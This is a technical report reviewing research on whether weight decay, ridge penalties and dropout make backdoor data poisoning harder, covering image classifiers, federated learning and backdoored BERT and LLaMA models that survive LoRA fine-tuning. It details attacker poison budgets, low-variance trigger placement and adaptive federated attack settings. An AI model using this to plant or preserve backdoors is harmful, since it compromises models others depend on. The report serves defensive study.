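A real penalty shrinks some weights more than others. By the ridge regression formula given earlier, in a direction with variance s the model keeps a share s/(s+λ) of the weight it would have without the penalty. In this training set the variance is 1 in every direction except that of the trigger, where the attacker has raised it to 1 + φα², or 1.25. At λ = 1, the model therefore keeps 56% of its trigger weight and 50% of the rest, so the weight vector gets shorter but points more directly at the trigger.

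In Granziol and Flynn's data, the penalty suppresses the trigger direction least because the data vary more along it than along any other direction. The corner-pixel trigger varies little, so a penalty suppresses it more than other features.

The benefit to the attacker is small, because raising λ can increase the ratio of the response to the noise by a factor of at most 1 + φα², which is 1.25 in this example. An increase of that size is visible only on the steep part of the curve. The setting also favours the attacker, because the trigger has to outweigh only patterns that the model has learned from noise by chance, which a penalty is good at removing. In a useful classifier, the trigger also has to outweigh the features that identify the input's true class.

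The backdoor learning slope is misleading here because it tracks the loss. With squared loss and the same φ and α, raising λ from 0 to 9 lowers the slope from about 0.30 to about 0.03, even though the attack becomes slightly more successful. A defender relying on the slope would wrongly conclude that the penalty had nearly removed the backdoor.

### Adding classes that compete with the trigger

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with this one, studies a model in which each class has its own average input. Inputs of the +1 class scatter around a point at distance m from the origin, and inputs of the −1 class scatter around the opposite point, so the classes are easier to tell apart when m is larger. As before, the attacker adds αv to some inputs of the −1 class and relabels them as +1. The paper assumes that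 the trigger direction v is perpendicular to the line between the class averages, which is reasonable because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular.

The theory covers several losses, but squared loss gives the clearest formula. Let s_c be the variance of the inputs along the class direction and s_t their variance along the trigger direction. The trigger weight is then, on average:

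$$\theta\cdot v=\frac{\tau\varphi\alpha\,\bigl[\lambda+\tau s_c+2\tau(1-\varphi)m^2\bigr]}{(\lambda+\tau s_c+\tau m^2)(\lambda+\tau s_t)+\tau\varphi\alpha^2\,\bigl[\lambda+\tau s_c+\tau(1-\varphi)m^2\bigr]}$$

τ corrects for the limited size of the training set. It equals 1 when the data are unlimited and is smaller otherwise, and it does not depend on the trigger. Setting m to 0 removes the classes and gives the trigger weight of Granziol and Flynn, without the extra factor of 2.

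In this formula λ is always added to a variance, so the penalty has the same effect as making the inputs vary more in every direction. It makes a large difference only in directions where λ is at least comparable to the inputs' own variance.

The numerator grows with α and the denominator with α², so the trigger weight rises to a peak and then falls. When φ is small, the peak is at about

$$\alpha^\star\approx\sqrt{\frac{\lambda+\tau s_t}{\tau\varphi}}$$

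The peak exists because the model only needs to give the poisoned examples a score near 1, and a small weight is enough for that if the trigger is very strong. With unlimited data, unit variances, m = 2 and φ = 5%, the exact formula gives a peak at a trigger strength of 4.6 when λ = 0, 6.4 when λ = 1 and 14.2 when λ = 9. A larger penalty also lowers the peak. For other convex losses, such as the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak exists but have no equally simple formula for it.

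The peak matters only to an attacker whose trigger must be weaker at test time than in training. Flynn and colleagues consider a case in which the size of a sticker on a stop sign limits the trigger at test time, but the attacker can freely edit the training images. Making the training trigger too strong then weakens the response at test time. If the trigger has the same strength in training and at test time, the response α(θ·v) keeps growing with α.

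To turn these weights into success rates, one also needs the variance of the score. Flynn and colleagues split it into a part from the class direction, a part from the trigger direction and a remainder that they call the noise floor. The noise floor comes from patterns that the model has fitted by chance. When every direction has unit variance, it equals

$$\zeta=\frac{c\,\gamma}{(\lambda+\tau)^2}$$

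where γ is the average squared error on the training set. It is proportional to c, the number of input dimensions per training example, so it disappears when data are unlimited. For a logistic regression that separates two CIFAR-10 classes, with c about 0.32, λ = 0.0001 and φ = 5%, the theory attributes about 20% of the score's variance to the noise floor, about 80% to the class direction and less than 0.5% to the trigger.

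Noise pushes every success rate towards 50%, so a strong attack becomes less reliable and a weak one succeeds by chance more often. Raising λ lowers the noise floor, which helped the attacker in the pure-noise model. In the new model, the trigger also has to outweigh the class signal, and λ affects their relative strength too.

Flynn and colleagues found that logistic regression on CIFAR-10 followed their predictions closely. A ResNet-18 trained on the same two classes also showed the peak in attack success, averaged over 25 runs. Their main results concern the strength and direction of the trigger, but their formulas also predict what happens when the owner changes λ.

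### A worked example with unlimited data

The following example uses the data model of Flynn and colleagues, but the calculation was done for this report. Assume unlimited data, squared loss and a variance of 1 in every direction. The noise floor is then zero and τ is 1. The trigger has the same strength α in training and at test time.

Only two weights matter: w_c along the class direction and w_t along the trigger direction. Multiply each training input by its label. The clean inputs then have an average position of m along the class direction and 0 along the trigger direction. The poisoned inputs came from the −1 class and now have the label +1, so their average position is −m along the class direction and α along the trigger direction. Setting the gradient of the penalized loss to zero gives two equations:

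$$(1+\lambda+m^2)\,w_c-\varphi\alpha m\,w_t=(1-2\varphi)\,m$$

$$-\varphi\alpha m\,w_c+(1+\lambda+\varphi\alpha^2)\,w_t=\varphi\alpha$$

Solving them, and leaving out a positive factor that both solutions share, gives:

$$w_c\propto m\,\bigl[(1-2\varphi)(1+\lambda)+\varphi(1-\varphi)\alpha^2\bigr],\qquad w_t\propto\varphi\alpha\,\bigl[1+\lambda+2(1-\varphi)m^2\bigr]$$

The average triggered input from the −1 class has the score αw_t − mw_c. The model changes its answer for this input when the score is above zero. Substituting the two weights, collecting the terms that contain φα² and dividing by 1+λ turns this condition into:

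$$\varphi\alpha^2\left[1+\frac{m^2(1-\varphi)}{1+\lambda}\right]>m^2(1-2\varphi)$$

λ appears in only one place, where it reduces the second term in the square bracket. Even an enormous penalty can do no more than remove that term. The condition then becomes φα² > m²(1−2φ), which holds for every φ above m²/(α²+2m²). An attacker who controls more than this share of the data flips the average triggered input whatever the penalty.

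With m = 2, a clean model classifies 97.7% of ordinary inputs correctly. With a trigger of strength 6, the results are:

| λ | φ that flips half of the triggered inputs | φ for 90% attack success | Attack success rate at φ = 5% | Clean accuracy at φ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 8.3% | 81% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 79% | 96.4% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67% | 96.8% |
| 9 | 7.0% | 13.1% | 31% | 97.4% |
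| very large | 9.1% | 13.9% | 16% | 97.6% |

A small penalty has almost no effect. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the attack success rate at φ = 5% by two percentage points, and λ = 0.01 would lower it by less than one point. The penalty starts to matter when λ is about as large as the variance of the inputs, which is 1 here.

At φ = 5%, a large penalty cuts the success rate from 81% to 16% and slightly improves clean accuracy, because the poisoned examples distort the model less. A clean model would misclassify only 2.3% of triggered inputs. The trigger still keeps some weight because a very large λ turns ridge regression into simple averaging, in which the weights point towards the average of the labelled inputs, including the poisoned ones.

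The increase in the poison budget is also limited. With a training set of 50,000, the attacker needs about 1,100 poisoned examples to flip half of the triggered inputs when there is no penalty, and about 4,500 when the penalty is very large. For small φ, the largest possible increase is a factor of roughly 1 + m², so the penalty helps most when the classes are easy to separate. The threshold rises only from 1.4% to 2.6% at m = 1, where a clean model is 84% accurate, but from 2.4% to 16.7% at m = 3, where a clean model is 99.9% accurate. This may partly explain why regularization protected the easy MNIST tasks of Cinà and colleagues better than their CIFAR-10 tasks.

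The change in the budget also depends on the success rate used to define it. A very large penalty multiplies the budget for 50% success by about 4.2 but the budget for 90% success by only about 1.7. The budget for 95% success hardly changes, because at φ of about 15.4% the attack succeeds about 95% of the time whatever λ is. Above that φ, a larger penalty helps the attacker. At φ = 20%, the success rate is 96% with no penalty and 99.8% with a very large one, while clean accuracy falls from 95% to 92%. With that much poison, the trigger accounts for more of the variation in the training inputs than the classes do, so the penalty shrinks the class weight more than the trigger weight. The penalty favoured the trigger in the pure-noise data for a similar reason.

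Raising λ in this example therefore steepens the poison-fraction curve and shifts its lower part to the right. A strong penalty helps a lot against an attacker who controls 3% of the data but not at all against one who controls 15%.

### Triggers where clean data do not vary

The example assumes that clean inputs vary as much along the trigger direction as along any other. An attacker can often choose a direction where they vary less. If the variance of clean inputs along the trigger is s instead of 1, the condition for flipping the average triggered input becomes:

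$$\varphi\alpha^2\,\bigl[1+\lambda+(1-\varphi)m^2\bigr]>m^2(1-2\varphi)(\lambda+s)$$

With s = 1, this is the same condition as before. With s = 0, as for a corner pixel that is dark in every clean image, λ is the only thing that resists the trigger. For m = 2 and α = 6, the thresholds are:

| λ | φ that flips half of the triggered inputs, s = 1 | φ that flips half of the triggered inputs, s = 0 |
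|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| very large | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In the s = 0 column, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the budget by ten, in line with the earlier result for learning speed. The budget is still small, rising from about 11 examples to about 109 in a training set of 50,000. An attacker who uses an empty direction needs far less poison than one who uses an ordinary direction until λ is close to 1, and the advantage disappears only when the penalty is very strong.

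Flynn and colleagues prove for squared loss that, among triggers of equal strength, the one along the direction in which the data vary least gets the largest weight. Their ResNet-18 showed the same pattern when they tested triggers along directions of different variance. The corners of MNIST images barely vary, so they are almost ideal for an attacker. A corner of a colour photograph varies with the background, so a patch there falls somewhere between the two columns.

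Granziol and Flynn offer another way to see where the trigger weight comes from. They first fit an ordinary regression, without a penalty, to the poisoned labels while leaving out the trigger, and record the errors e. The poisoned examples have large errors, because they look like one class but have the label of another. They then add the trigger as one more input feature, x_new, and calculate its weight directly:

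$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{x_{\text{new}}\cdot e}{x_{\text{new}}\cdot(I-P)\,x_{\text{new}}}$$

The numerator measures how well the trigger explains the errors. P is the matrix that predicts x_new from the other features, so the denominator measures how much of the trigger those features cannot predict. On MNIST, the predicted changes in the weights matched those of a retrained model almost exactly. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a follow-up by Granziol, again found a close match. Its regression classified 85% of digits correctly, compared with 90% for logistic regression, so regression with squared loss is a reasonable substitute for ordinary classification on this dataset.

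A penalty adds nλ to the denominator and slightly changes e and P. Suppose the trigger is a single pixel with a brightness of 1 in the poisoned images and 0 in all others, and the other pixels cannot predict it. Its weight is then the average error on the poisoned images multiplied by φ/(φ+λ). When the poison fraction φ is 1%, a λ of 0.0001 leaves 99% of that weight, a λ of 0.01 leaves half and a λ of 0.1 leaves 9%. For a single pixel like this, the penalty has to be about as large as the poison fraction before it makes much difference. With a patch of nine such pixels, 47% of the response remains at λ = 0.1.

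These results all assume that the variance of each input direction is fixed before training starts. A deep network builds its own features during training, and it can turn a faint patch into a feature that varies strongly between poisoned and clean examples. Granziol and Flynn say that their theory does not extend to deep architectures, although their experiments on deep networks showed similar patterns. The penalty also affects which features a deep network builds, and the linear formulas do not describe this.

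## What does weight decay do to backdoors in deep networks?

The linear theory, in which a larger penalty usually makes a trigger harder to plant, does not cover deep networks, so only experiments can show the effect of weight decay there. Few researchers have run such experiments, and the results of the two most direct ones seem to conflict. Granziol and Flynn trained an image classifier on poisoned data and found that less weight decay weakened the attack. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, studied a model that many parties train together and found that the backdoor faded sooner when the honest parties used more weight decay.

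### Less decay, weaker attack

Granziol and Flynn trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 210 epochs, using gradient descent on batches of 128 images. They cut the learning rate tenfold after each third of the run, and their default weight decay was 0.0005. They varied the learning rate and weight decay together in a grid of 24 runs. At ordinary learning rates and low poison fractions, attack success was lower when weight decay was lower.

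The restriction to low poison fractions matters, because an attack that already succeeds nearly every time cannot show the effect of any setting. Their results for two learning rates show where there is room for change:

| φ | Poisoned images | Attack success, learning rate 0.01 | Clean accuracy | Attack success, learning rate 0.03 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.4% | 84.9% | 77.2% | 88.9% |
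| 0.3% | 150 | 70.5% | 84.6% | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 90.2% | 84.1% | 95.4% | 89.4% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 96.4% | 84.3% | 97.7% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 97.9% | 84.2% | 98.6% | 88.7% |

With the lower learning rate, the attacker needs about 500 poisoned images for 90% success instead of about 150. This is still a poor defence, because it also lowers clean accuracy by four to five points. Above φ = 3%, the learning rate hardly matters to the attacker, and weight decay probably wouldn't either.

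An appendix gives a longer series of experiments with a learning rate of 0.1 and the default weight decay. Clean accuracy is about 70%, which suggests the dataset is CIFAR-100, a harder one with 100 classes. The backdoor's success rate was 2% with five poisoned images among 50,000, 51% with fifteen and 70% with fifty. So a deep network can learn a trigger from a few poisoned images at a standard weight decay.

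The grid is weak evidence for the effect of weight decay, and the finding is best read as a tendency in one architecture. Twenty-four runs across two training settings leave little room to repeat runs with different random seeds, and on the steep part of the curve, a small change in the number of learned examples can greatly change the success rate.

It is still surprising, because theory for wide neural networks predicts the opposite. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* models such networks as kernel ridge regression, in which each training example pulls the answers for similar inputs towards its own label. Suppose m poisoned examples lie very close together, and only they affect the answer at the trigger. If the kernel gives identical inputs a similarity of 1, their pull on a triggered input close to them is roughly:

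$$\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}=\frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\lambda}$$

Here n is the size of the training set. The same expression appeared for a single-pixel trigger in a linear model. Doubling λ doubles the number of poisoned examples needed for the same effect, whereas in Granziol and Flynn's network more weight decay tended to help the attacker.

### Why weight decay can act like a learning rate

A likely cause is normalization. Residual networks contain batch normalization layers, which take the signals leaving a layer, subtract their average over the current batch of images and divide by their standard deviation. Doubling all the weights in the layer before doubles both its signals and their standard deviation, so the division cancels the change and the network computes the same function. Shrinking those weights doesn't simplify the function either, so weight decay on such a layer does not by itself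 make the model stiffer.

It does change what the next training step does. Let w be the weights of a normalized layer and ‖w‖ their length. Since only the direction of w affects the output, the gradient is at right angles to w, and doubling the length of w halves the gradient. Write G for the size of the gradient when w has length 1. One step of plain gradient descent then turns w by an angle of

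$$\frac{\eta\,G}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

so shorter weights turn faster. Each sideways step also lengthens w slightly, while decay shortens it. With λ for the decay strength, so that each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, the two effects balance when

$$\lVert w\rVert^4=\frac{\eta\,G^2}{2\lambda}$$

Substituting this length into the formula for the angle gives a turn of √(2ηλ) per step. The turn depends only on the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ, so quadrupling either one doubles it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights turn by 0.01 radians per step, or a little over half a degree.

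This may explain the result. In Granziol and Flynn's table, a lower learning rate η weakens the attack. If a lower weight decay λ also makes the weights turn more slowly, it should weaken the attack for the same reason, and their two observations would be one effect. One could test this by changing η and λ in opposite directions, keeping their product fixed, and checking whether the attack success rate stays the same.

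The explanation usually doesn't apply to the final layer, which turns features into class scores. That layer usually has no normalization after it, so weight decay acts as an ordinary penalty there and limits how confident the network can be. Without momentum, lengthening and shortening take on the order of 1/(4ηλ) steps to balance, which is 5,000 steps or about 13 epochs at the settings above. After the first tenfold cut in the learning rate, they take ten times as long, more than the 70 epochs before the next cut. The formula therefore describes the early part of training best.

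Experiments with another penalty on the same type of network suggest that the sign depends on what the penalty restrains. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert^2$$

A larger κ makes the network's answer less sensitive to small changes in the image. In 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attack success fell as κ rose, but clean accuracy always fell too. The paper notes that in linear regression this penalty does the same thing as a larger λ, so the linear theory predicts the same effect for both. In a normalized network the two differ, because rescaling the weights leaves the function and its input gradients unchanged. Shrinking the weights therefore doesn't reduce the gradient penalty, and training has to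 change the function to reduce it.

### Weight decay among honest clients

In federated learning, the defender and the attacker have separate training settings. Many participants, called clients, train one shared model, each on its own data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each of these clients trains the model for a few epochs and returns the change in weights, and the server adds the average change to the shared model. Google uses this method for next-word prediction in its phone keyboard.

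An attacker who controls a client can switch off regularization in its training, but the honest clients still use the settings the server sends them. Lachnit and Karame therefore asked whether the honest clients' settings alone can weaken a backdoor.

They model the system as two groups, with a share α of malicious clients. F_b is the loss of the honest group on the main task and F_m is the loss of the malicious group on the backdoor. In each round t the shared weights change as follows:

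$$\theta^{t}=\theta^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_b^t+\alpha\,\Delta_m^t$$

The change Δ_b is the sum of the honest group's local steps. At each local step s, starting from v_b = 0, the honest group computes

$$v_b^{s}=\nabla F_b(\theta_b^{s})+\lambda_b\,\theta_b^{s}+\mu_b\,v_b^{s-1},\qquad \theta_b^{s+1}=\theta_b^{s}-\eta_b\,v_b^{s}$$

where λ_b is the honest weight decay, μ_b the momentum and η_b the learning rate. The malicious group follows the same rule with its own λ_m and μ_m, and with a learning rate β times as large as the honest one. (As printed, the recursion subtracts Δ_b and Δ_m, although both already point downhill. The version here has the sign corrected.) Putting θ^t into F_m gives the backdoor loss after round t. A lower backdoor loss means a more successful attack.

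With one local step and no momentum, the whole round reduces to one line:

$$\theta^{t}=\bigl[1-\eta_b\bigl((1-\alpha)\lambda_b+\alpha\beta\lambda_m\bigr)\bigr]\theta^{t-1}-\eta_b\bigl[(1-\alpha)\nabla F_b+\alpha\beta\nabla F_m\bigr]$$

The shared model shrinks at a rate that is a weighted average of the honest and malicious clients' weight decays. If 10% of clients are malicious and all clients use the same learning rate, the honest clients' decay counts for nine tenths of that average. Attackers who set their own decay to zero therefore remove only the remaining tenth.

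Lachnit and Karame simulated the recursion to study the learning rate, momentum, batch size and number of local epochs. They used a very small network and a task with two-number inputs, with a backdoor that relabels one region of the input space, and averaged the backdoor loss over 200 rounds. A higher learning rate for honest participants raised the backdoor loss, and the attacker could lower it only to a certain point by raising its own learning rate. For weight decay, they argue from the equation that shrinking large parameters hinders the backdoor, then go straight to measurements without simulating it.

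The measurements used ResNet20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10. The server picked 10 of the 100 clients in each round, and 10% of all clients were malicious. The attack began after 1,000 rounds of honest training, when clean accuracy had reached about 86%, and lasted 200 rounds. Training then continued for 4,000 rounds without the attacker. The default weight decay was 0.0005.

The study tested four published attacks. A3FL adjusts the trigger to make it hard for honest clients to erase. Chameleon makes the network's internal features for poisoned images resemble those of the target class. DarkFed needs no data from the real task. FCBA splits the trigger into pieces, and the malicious clients train on different combinations of them. The study measured attack success and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the backdoor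 succeeds more than half the time.

Raising the honest clients' weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered the highest values the attacker reached:

| Attack | Drop in attack success during the attack (points) | Drop after the attack, up to (points) | Reduction in lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 1.8 | 35.1 | 96% |
| Chameleon | 4.7 | 3.5 | 70% |
| DarkFed | 14.5 | 1.1 | 100% |
| FCBA | 9.9 | 11.9 | 62% |

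Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points, except under FCBA, where it fell by up to 6.2. Lachnit and Karame attribute the larger loss to FCBA scaling up its updates, which can destabilize the shared model. The drops in backdoor success after the attack look small for Chameleon and DarkFed because both backdoors had already faded to below 15%.

Weight decay affects how long a backdoor lasts much more than it affects the backdoor during the attack, when the malicious clients keep rebuilding what the decay removes. If some part of the weights serves only the trigger, and the honest clients' data neither reinforce nor oppose it, weight decay shrinks that part at every step. The shrinkage after the attack can be roughly estimated. If the clients share CIFAR-10 equally, each has 500 images and takes 14 steps per round at the default settings, while the learning rate falls by 0.1% per round. Over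 the 4,000 rounds after the attack, with momentum included, this part keeps about 81% of its size at a weight decay of 0.0001 and about 12% at 0.001.

### Separating weight decay from the other settings

The study's most striking figures come from changing several settings at once, so they say little about weight decay. Lachnit and Karame also ran a regression on the results of their one-at-a-time experiments, which puts the settings on a common scale. The table gives the estimated change for an increase of one normalized unit in each honest setting, with the estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero in brackets:

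| Honest clients' setting | Attack success during the attack (points) | Attack success after the attack (points) | Lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | (−0.8) | −1.7 | −94 |
| Learning rate | −8.5 | −1.8 | −52 |
| Local epochs | −9.1 | −1.5 | −59 |
| Batch size | (+2.9) | +2.5 | +132 |
| Momentum | (−2.2) | (−0.4) | (−19) |

During the attack, weight decay has the smallest estimated effect of the five settings. Its estimated effect on the backdoor's lifespan, which averages about 159 rounds, is second only to that of batch size. The regression explains only 16% to 19% of the variation in each measure, so it cannot predict the outcome of a particular attack. It is also linear, and the underlying runs each varied only one kind of setting, so it does not show how settings act in combination.

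Over the range tested, weight decay had much less effect during the attack than the learning rate and the number of local epochs. Those two have the strongest effect because they determine how far the honest clients move the model. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut Chameleon's best success rate by 52 points and DarkFed's by 41. Raising the number of local epochs from 2 to 20 cut Chameleon's by 62 points and DarkFed's by 35.

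### Attackers who tune their settings in reply

The server sends the honest clients' settings to every client, including the malicious ones, so an attacker can choose its own settings after seeing them. The defender has to choose first, without knowing which attack is coming. For example, if the honest learning rate is 0.1, an FCBA attacker gains about 11 points of attack success by using 0.2 instead.

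Lachnit and Karame modelled two kinds of adaptive attacker. The greedy one takes each honest setting in turn and picks the malicious value that gave the highest attack success in the earlier experiments. The other searches over all its settings jointly, which takes far more computation. Some versions of both also had to keep the loss of clean accuracy within 5 percentage points, since a large loss might alert the server. The greedy attacker came close to the stronger joint attacker, so Lachnit and Karame used the greedy one to look for good honest settings, meaning combinations that no other combination beats on both clean accuracy and attack success.

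Adapting helped the attackers, but the honest clients' settings limited how much. With the recommended settings and no other defence, A3FL's success rate fell by up to 20.9 points and its lifespan by up to 98.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The learning rate, batch size, local epochs and weight decay together weakened the attack, and weight decay may have contributed little to the drop in success rate but a lot to the drop in lifespan.

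The weight-decay comparison in the previous table accounts for one way attackers can adapt, because the experiment also varied the malicious clients' decay and the table shows the highest success they achieved. The attacker's weight decay has no further effect after the attacker leaves, which is when the honest clients' decay matters most.

Lachnit and Karame compiled the settings of 15 published attacks. In four of them, including Chameleon, the malicious clients used a weight decay of 0.005, ten times the honest clients' 0.0005. Lachnit and Karame suspect that, in general, a backdoor is harder to erase when the attacker trains it with more regularization, though they raise this point about small batches, not weight decay.

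### Backdoors that are already in the weights

Fine-tuning a downloaded model resembles the period after a federated attack, because the owner trains on clean data and hopes the backdoor will fade. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, planted backdoors in language models and then fine-tuned them on clean text. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with methods that update only a few parameters. One of these is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

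Zhao and colleagues first tested BERT, an older language model, on judging whether film reviews are positive, with the rare word "mn" as the trigger. The attack still succeeded 78% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 99.7% after LoRA. With a whole sentence as the trigger and the larger model LLaMA, ordinary fine-tuning reduced attack success to 14%, while LoRA left it at 100%. They conclude that a backdoor survives when training changes too few of the weights that carry it.

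Under LoRA, weight decay acts only on the small correction and shrinks it towards zero, which pulls the model back towards the weights that the owner downloaded, including the backdoor. This differs from the federated experiments, where the honest clients shrank every weight that carried the backdoor.

### How far the results can be reconciled

Most of the apparent conflict comes from whether the poisoned examples stay in the training data. In Granziol and Flynn's experiment they stay until the last epoch, so the gradient keeps restoring whatever trigger weights the decay removes. In the federated experiments the attacker leaves after 200 rounds, and decay then gradually removes whatever the remaining data do not reinforce. Weight decay can therefore help a model forget a backdoor once the poisoned data are gone, even if it did not prevent the model from learning it.

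The federated attack phase is the closer comparison because poisoned examples are still arriving, and the results there disagree only slightly. Lachnit and Karame found drops of 2 to 15 points, but these were not statistically significant in the regression. Granziol and Flynn found an effect in the opposite direction, but only at low φ.

Normalization may explain the rest. In the centralized experiment, a larger weight decay makes the network's weights change direction faster in response to both clean and poisoned examples. In the federated experiments, all clients start each round from the same shared model. If the honest clients' decay has shrunk that model's weights, the malicious clients' steps also turn those weights further, so the honest clients would gain little advantage until the attacker leaves. This could apply to ResNet20, which normally uses batch normalization, but neither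 experiment measured the norm of the weights.

The tested range is also narrow. Lachnit and Karame tested weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the honest clients in the attacks they surveyed used at most 0.0005. In the linear theory, penalties of this size barely affect a trigger placed where clean images vary normally. Cinà and colleagues stopped backdoors in convex models with far stronger penalties, but a deep network trained with a comparable penalty might not learn its main task at all. The deep-network results therefore apply to ordinary weight decay and don't show what an extreme value would do.

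Few experiments on deep networks vary both weight decay and poison fraction over several values, and Granziol and Flynn's comes closest. Lachnit and Karame kept the malicious share at 10% in their weight-decay experiments, so their results don't give a poison budget. Measuring how weight decay changes the budget would need a poison-fraction curve for each of several decay values, with φ between about 0.01% and 1%, where the attack partly succeeds. It would also need several random seeds per point, and a second set of runs in which the learning rate changes to keep ηλ constant. Granziol and Flynn report 42 minutes for one 110-layer run on a data-centre GPU. At that speed, five decay values, six poison fractions and five seeds would take about 105 hours, and a second set of the same size would double that.

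## Does dropout slow the learning of a trigger?

A model's owner can use dropout during training, which might raise the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs. Researchers can also apply dropout to a trained model to see how much of the network the backdoor needs. Most direct measurements are of trained models, and they show that a backdoor can survive the loss of most of a layer. The closest evidence on dropout during training comes from studies of memorization, but a trigger differs from a memorized example in ways that probably make dropout less useful against it.

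### Why dropout could work either way

Training with dropout favors features that many units share. Suppose a network can recognize one odd training image only through a particular combination of ten units. If dropout switches off half of the units at each step, all ten are on together about once in a thousand steps, so the network can rarely use the combination. If instead the ten units all detect the same feature and any one of them is enough, dropout removes the feature only about once in a thousand steps.

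Many units can learn to detect a trigger independently, because it looks the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the attacker's label.

For a linear model with squared loss, one can work out the effect by hand. Let p be the probability that an input stays on, and let w̃ be the weights used at test time, after the usual scaling by p. Averaged over the random choices, the loss on one training example is

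$$\Bigl(y-\sum_j x_j\tilde w_j\Bigr)^2+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j x_j^2\,\tilde w_j^2$$

The second term penalizes large weights, but it multiplies each squared weight by the square of its input. If a corner pixel again has a brightness of 1 in the poisoned images and 0 elsewhere, the penalty on its weight, averaged over the training set, is proportional to φ. The benefit of fitting the poisoned images is also proportional to φ, so φ cancels out. If e is the average error on the poisoned images before the model uses the pixel, and the other weights stay fixed, the pixel gets a weight of pe at any φ. Under weight decay, by the earlier calculation, it gets eφ/(φ+λ). Weight decay therefore shrinks the weights of rare features most, while this form of dropout shrinks those of rare and common features by the same factor.

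A larger trigger escapes almost entirely. With k identical pixels, the response to the trigger is

$$e\cdot\frac{k}{k+(1-p)/p}$$

When dropout removes half of the inputs, a single pixel keeps 50% of its response and a 3×3 patch keeps 90%. By this calculation, dropout might stop a one-pixel trigger but would barely change the amount of poisoned data needed for an ordinary patch. The calculation is only a guide for dropout inside a deep network, which acts on learned features.

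Dropout could help the attacker when φ is very low. A network can fit a handful of poisoned images by memorizing each one, which creates no backdoor, or by learning the trigger they share. If dropout makes memorizing harder, learning the trigger becomes the easier way to reduce the loss. This would matter most with about five to fifteen poisoned images, where attack success rose sharply in Granziol and Flynn's experiments. This is a conjecture, because those experiments did not vary dropout.

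### Random labels and planted secrets

The best-known evidence that dropout hinders memorization comes from Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with either its real labels or random ones, which a network can fit only by memorizing. They tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, weight decay from 0 to 1, and several kinds of added noise, training a separate network for each setting and dataset. For each technique, they compared how well networks fitted the random labels with how accurately networks trained on the real labels classified new images.

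Dropout was the most effective single technique. It substantially reduced the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on the real task. Adding adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, worked even better.

Other experiments show the limits of this result. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks could still fit random labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with half of the units in their fully connected layers dropped. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks reached zero training error on random labels in a set-up that allows both dropout and weight decay. The findings are compatible if dropout mainly slows memorization, as Arpit and colleagues describe it. They measured training accuracy at the end of a fixed schedule, and their dropout rates went well above one half.

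The same work gives a reason to doubt that the effect extends to triggers. When Arpit and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks reached their best accuracy on new images before fitting the random labels. They conclude that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorize exceptions later. A poisoned image has a wrong label, like an exception, but it shares a simple pattern, the trigger, with every other poisoned image.

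Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, studied memorization in language models by planting "canaries" in the training text. A canary is a random sequence in a fixed format, such as a sentence that ends in a random nine-digit number. After training, they ranked the planted sequence among all the sequences that could have filled the same slot, in order of the probability that the model gave them. With R as the set of candidates, the measure of memorization is

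$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so a planted number's exposure reaches its maximum of about 30 when it ranks first among them. A sequence the model never saw has a median exposure of 1.

A few copies of a sequence were often enough for a model to memorize it. A translation model fully memorized a canary that appeared four times. Carlini and colleagues also inserted a sequence of eight random words five times into 500 megabytes of Wikipedia text and trained word-level models on it with different settings. The most accurate model memorized the sequence so well that an attacker could have extracted it, but other models with similar accuracy memorized it much less. Training settings can therefore change memorization a great deal with little effect on accuracy. The amount of other data matters too. In a commercial email-completion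 model trained on about a billion sequences, 10,000 copies of a canary raised its exposure only to 10.

Carlini and colleagues also considered dropout and weight decay as countermeasures, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But results about canaries would only partly carry over to backdoors, because the model has to learn different things for a secret than for a trigger.

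Every copy of a canary is identical, so the model can store the whole sequence. Poisoned examples share only the trigger and the label, so the model has to separate the trigger from the rest. An attacker who wants a secret needs the model to reproduce one training sequence, while a backdoor has to work on inputs the model has never seen, which memorization alone doesn't ensure. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on new images.

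A 7 with a bright corner and the label 1 also conflicts with thousands of clean 7s, whereas nothing else in the training text conflicts with a canary such as a random number. A model can therefore learn a canary from only a few copies, but it may need more poisoned images to learn a trigger, enough to outweigh the clean images they resemble.

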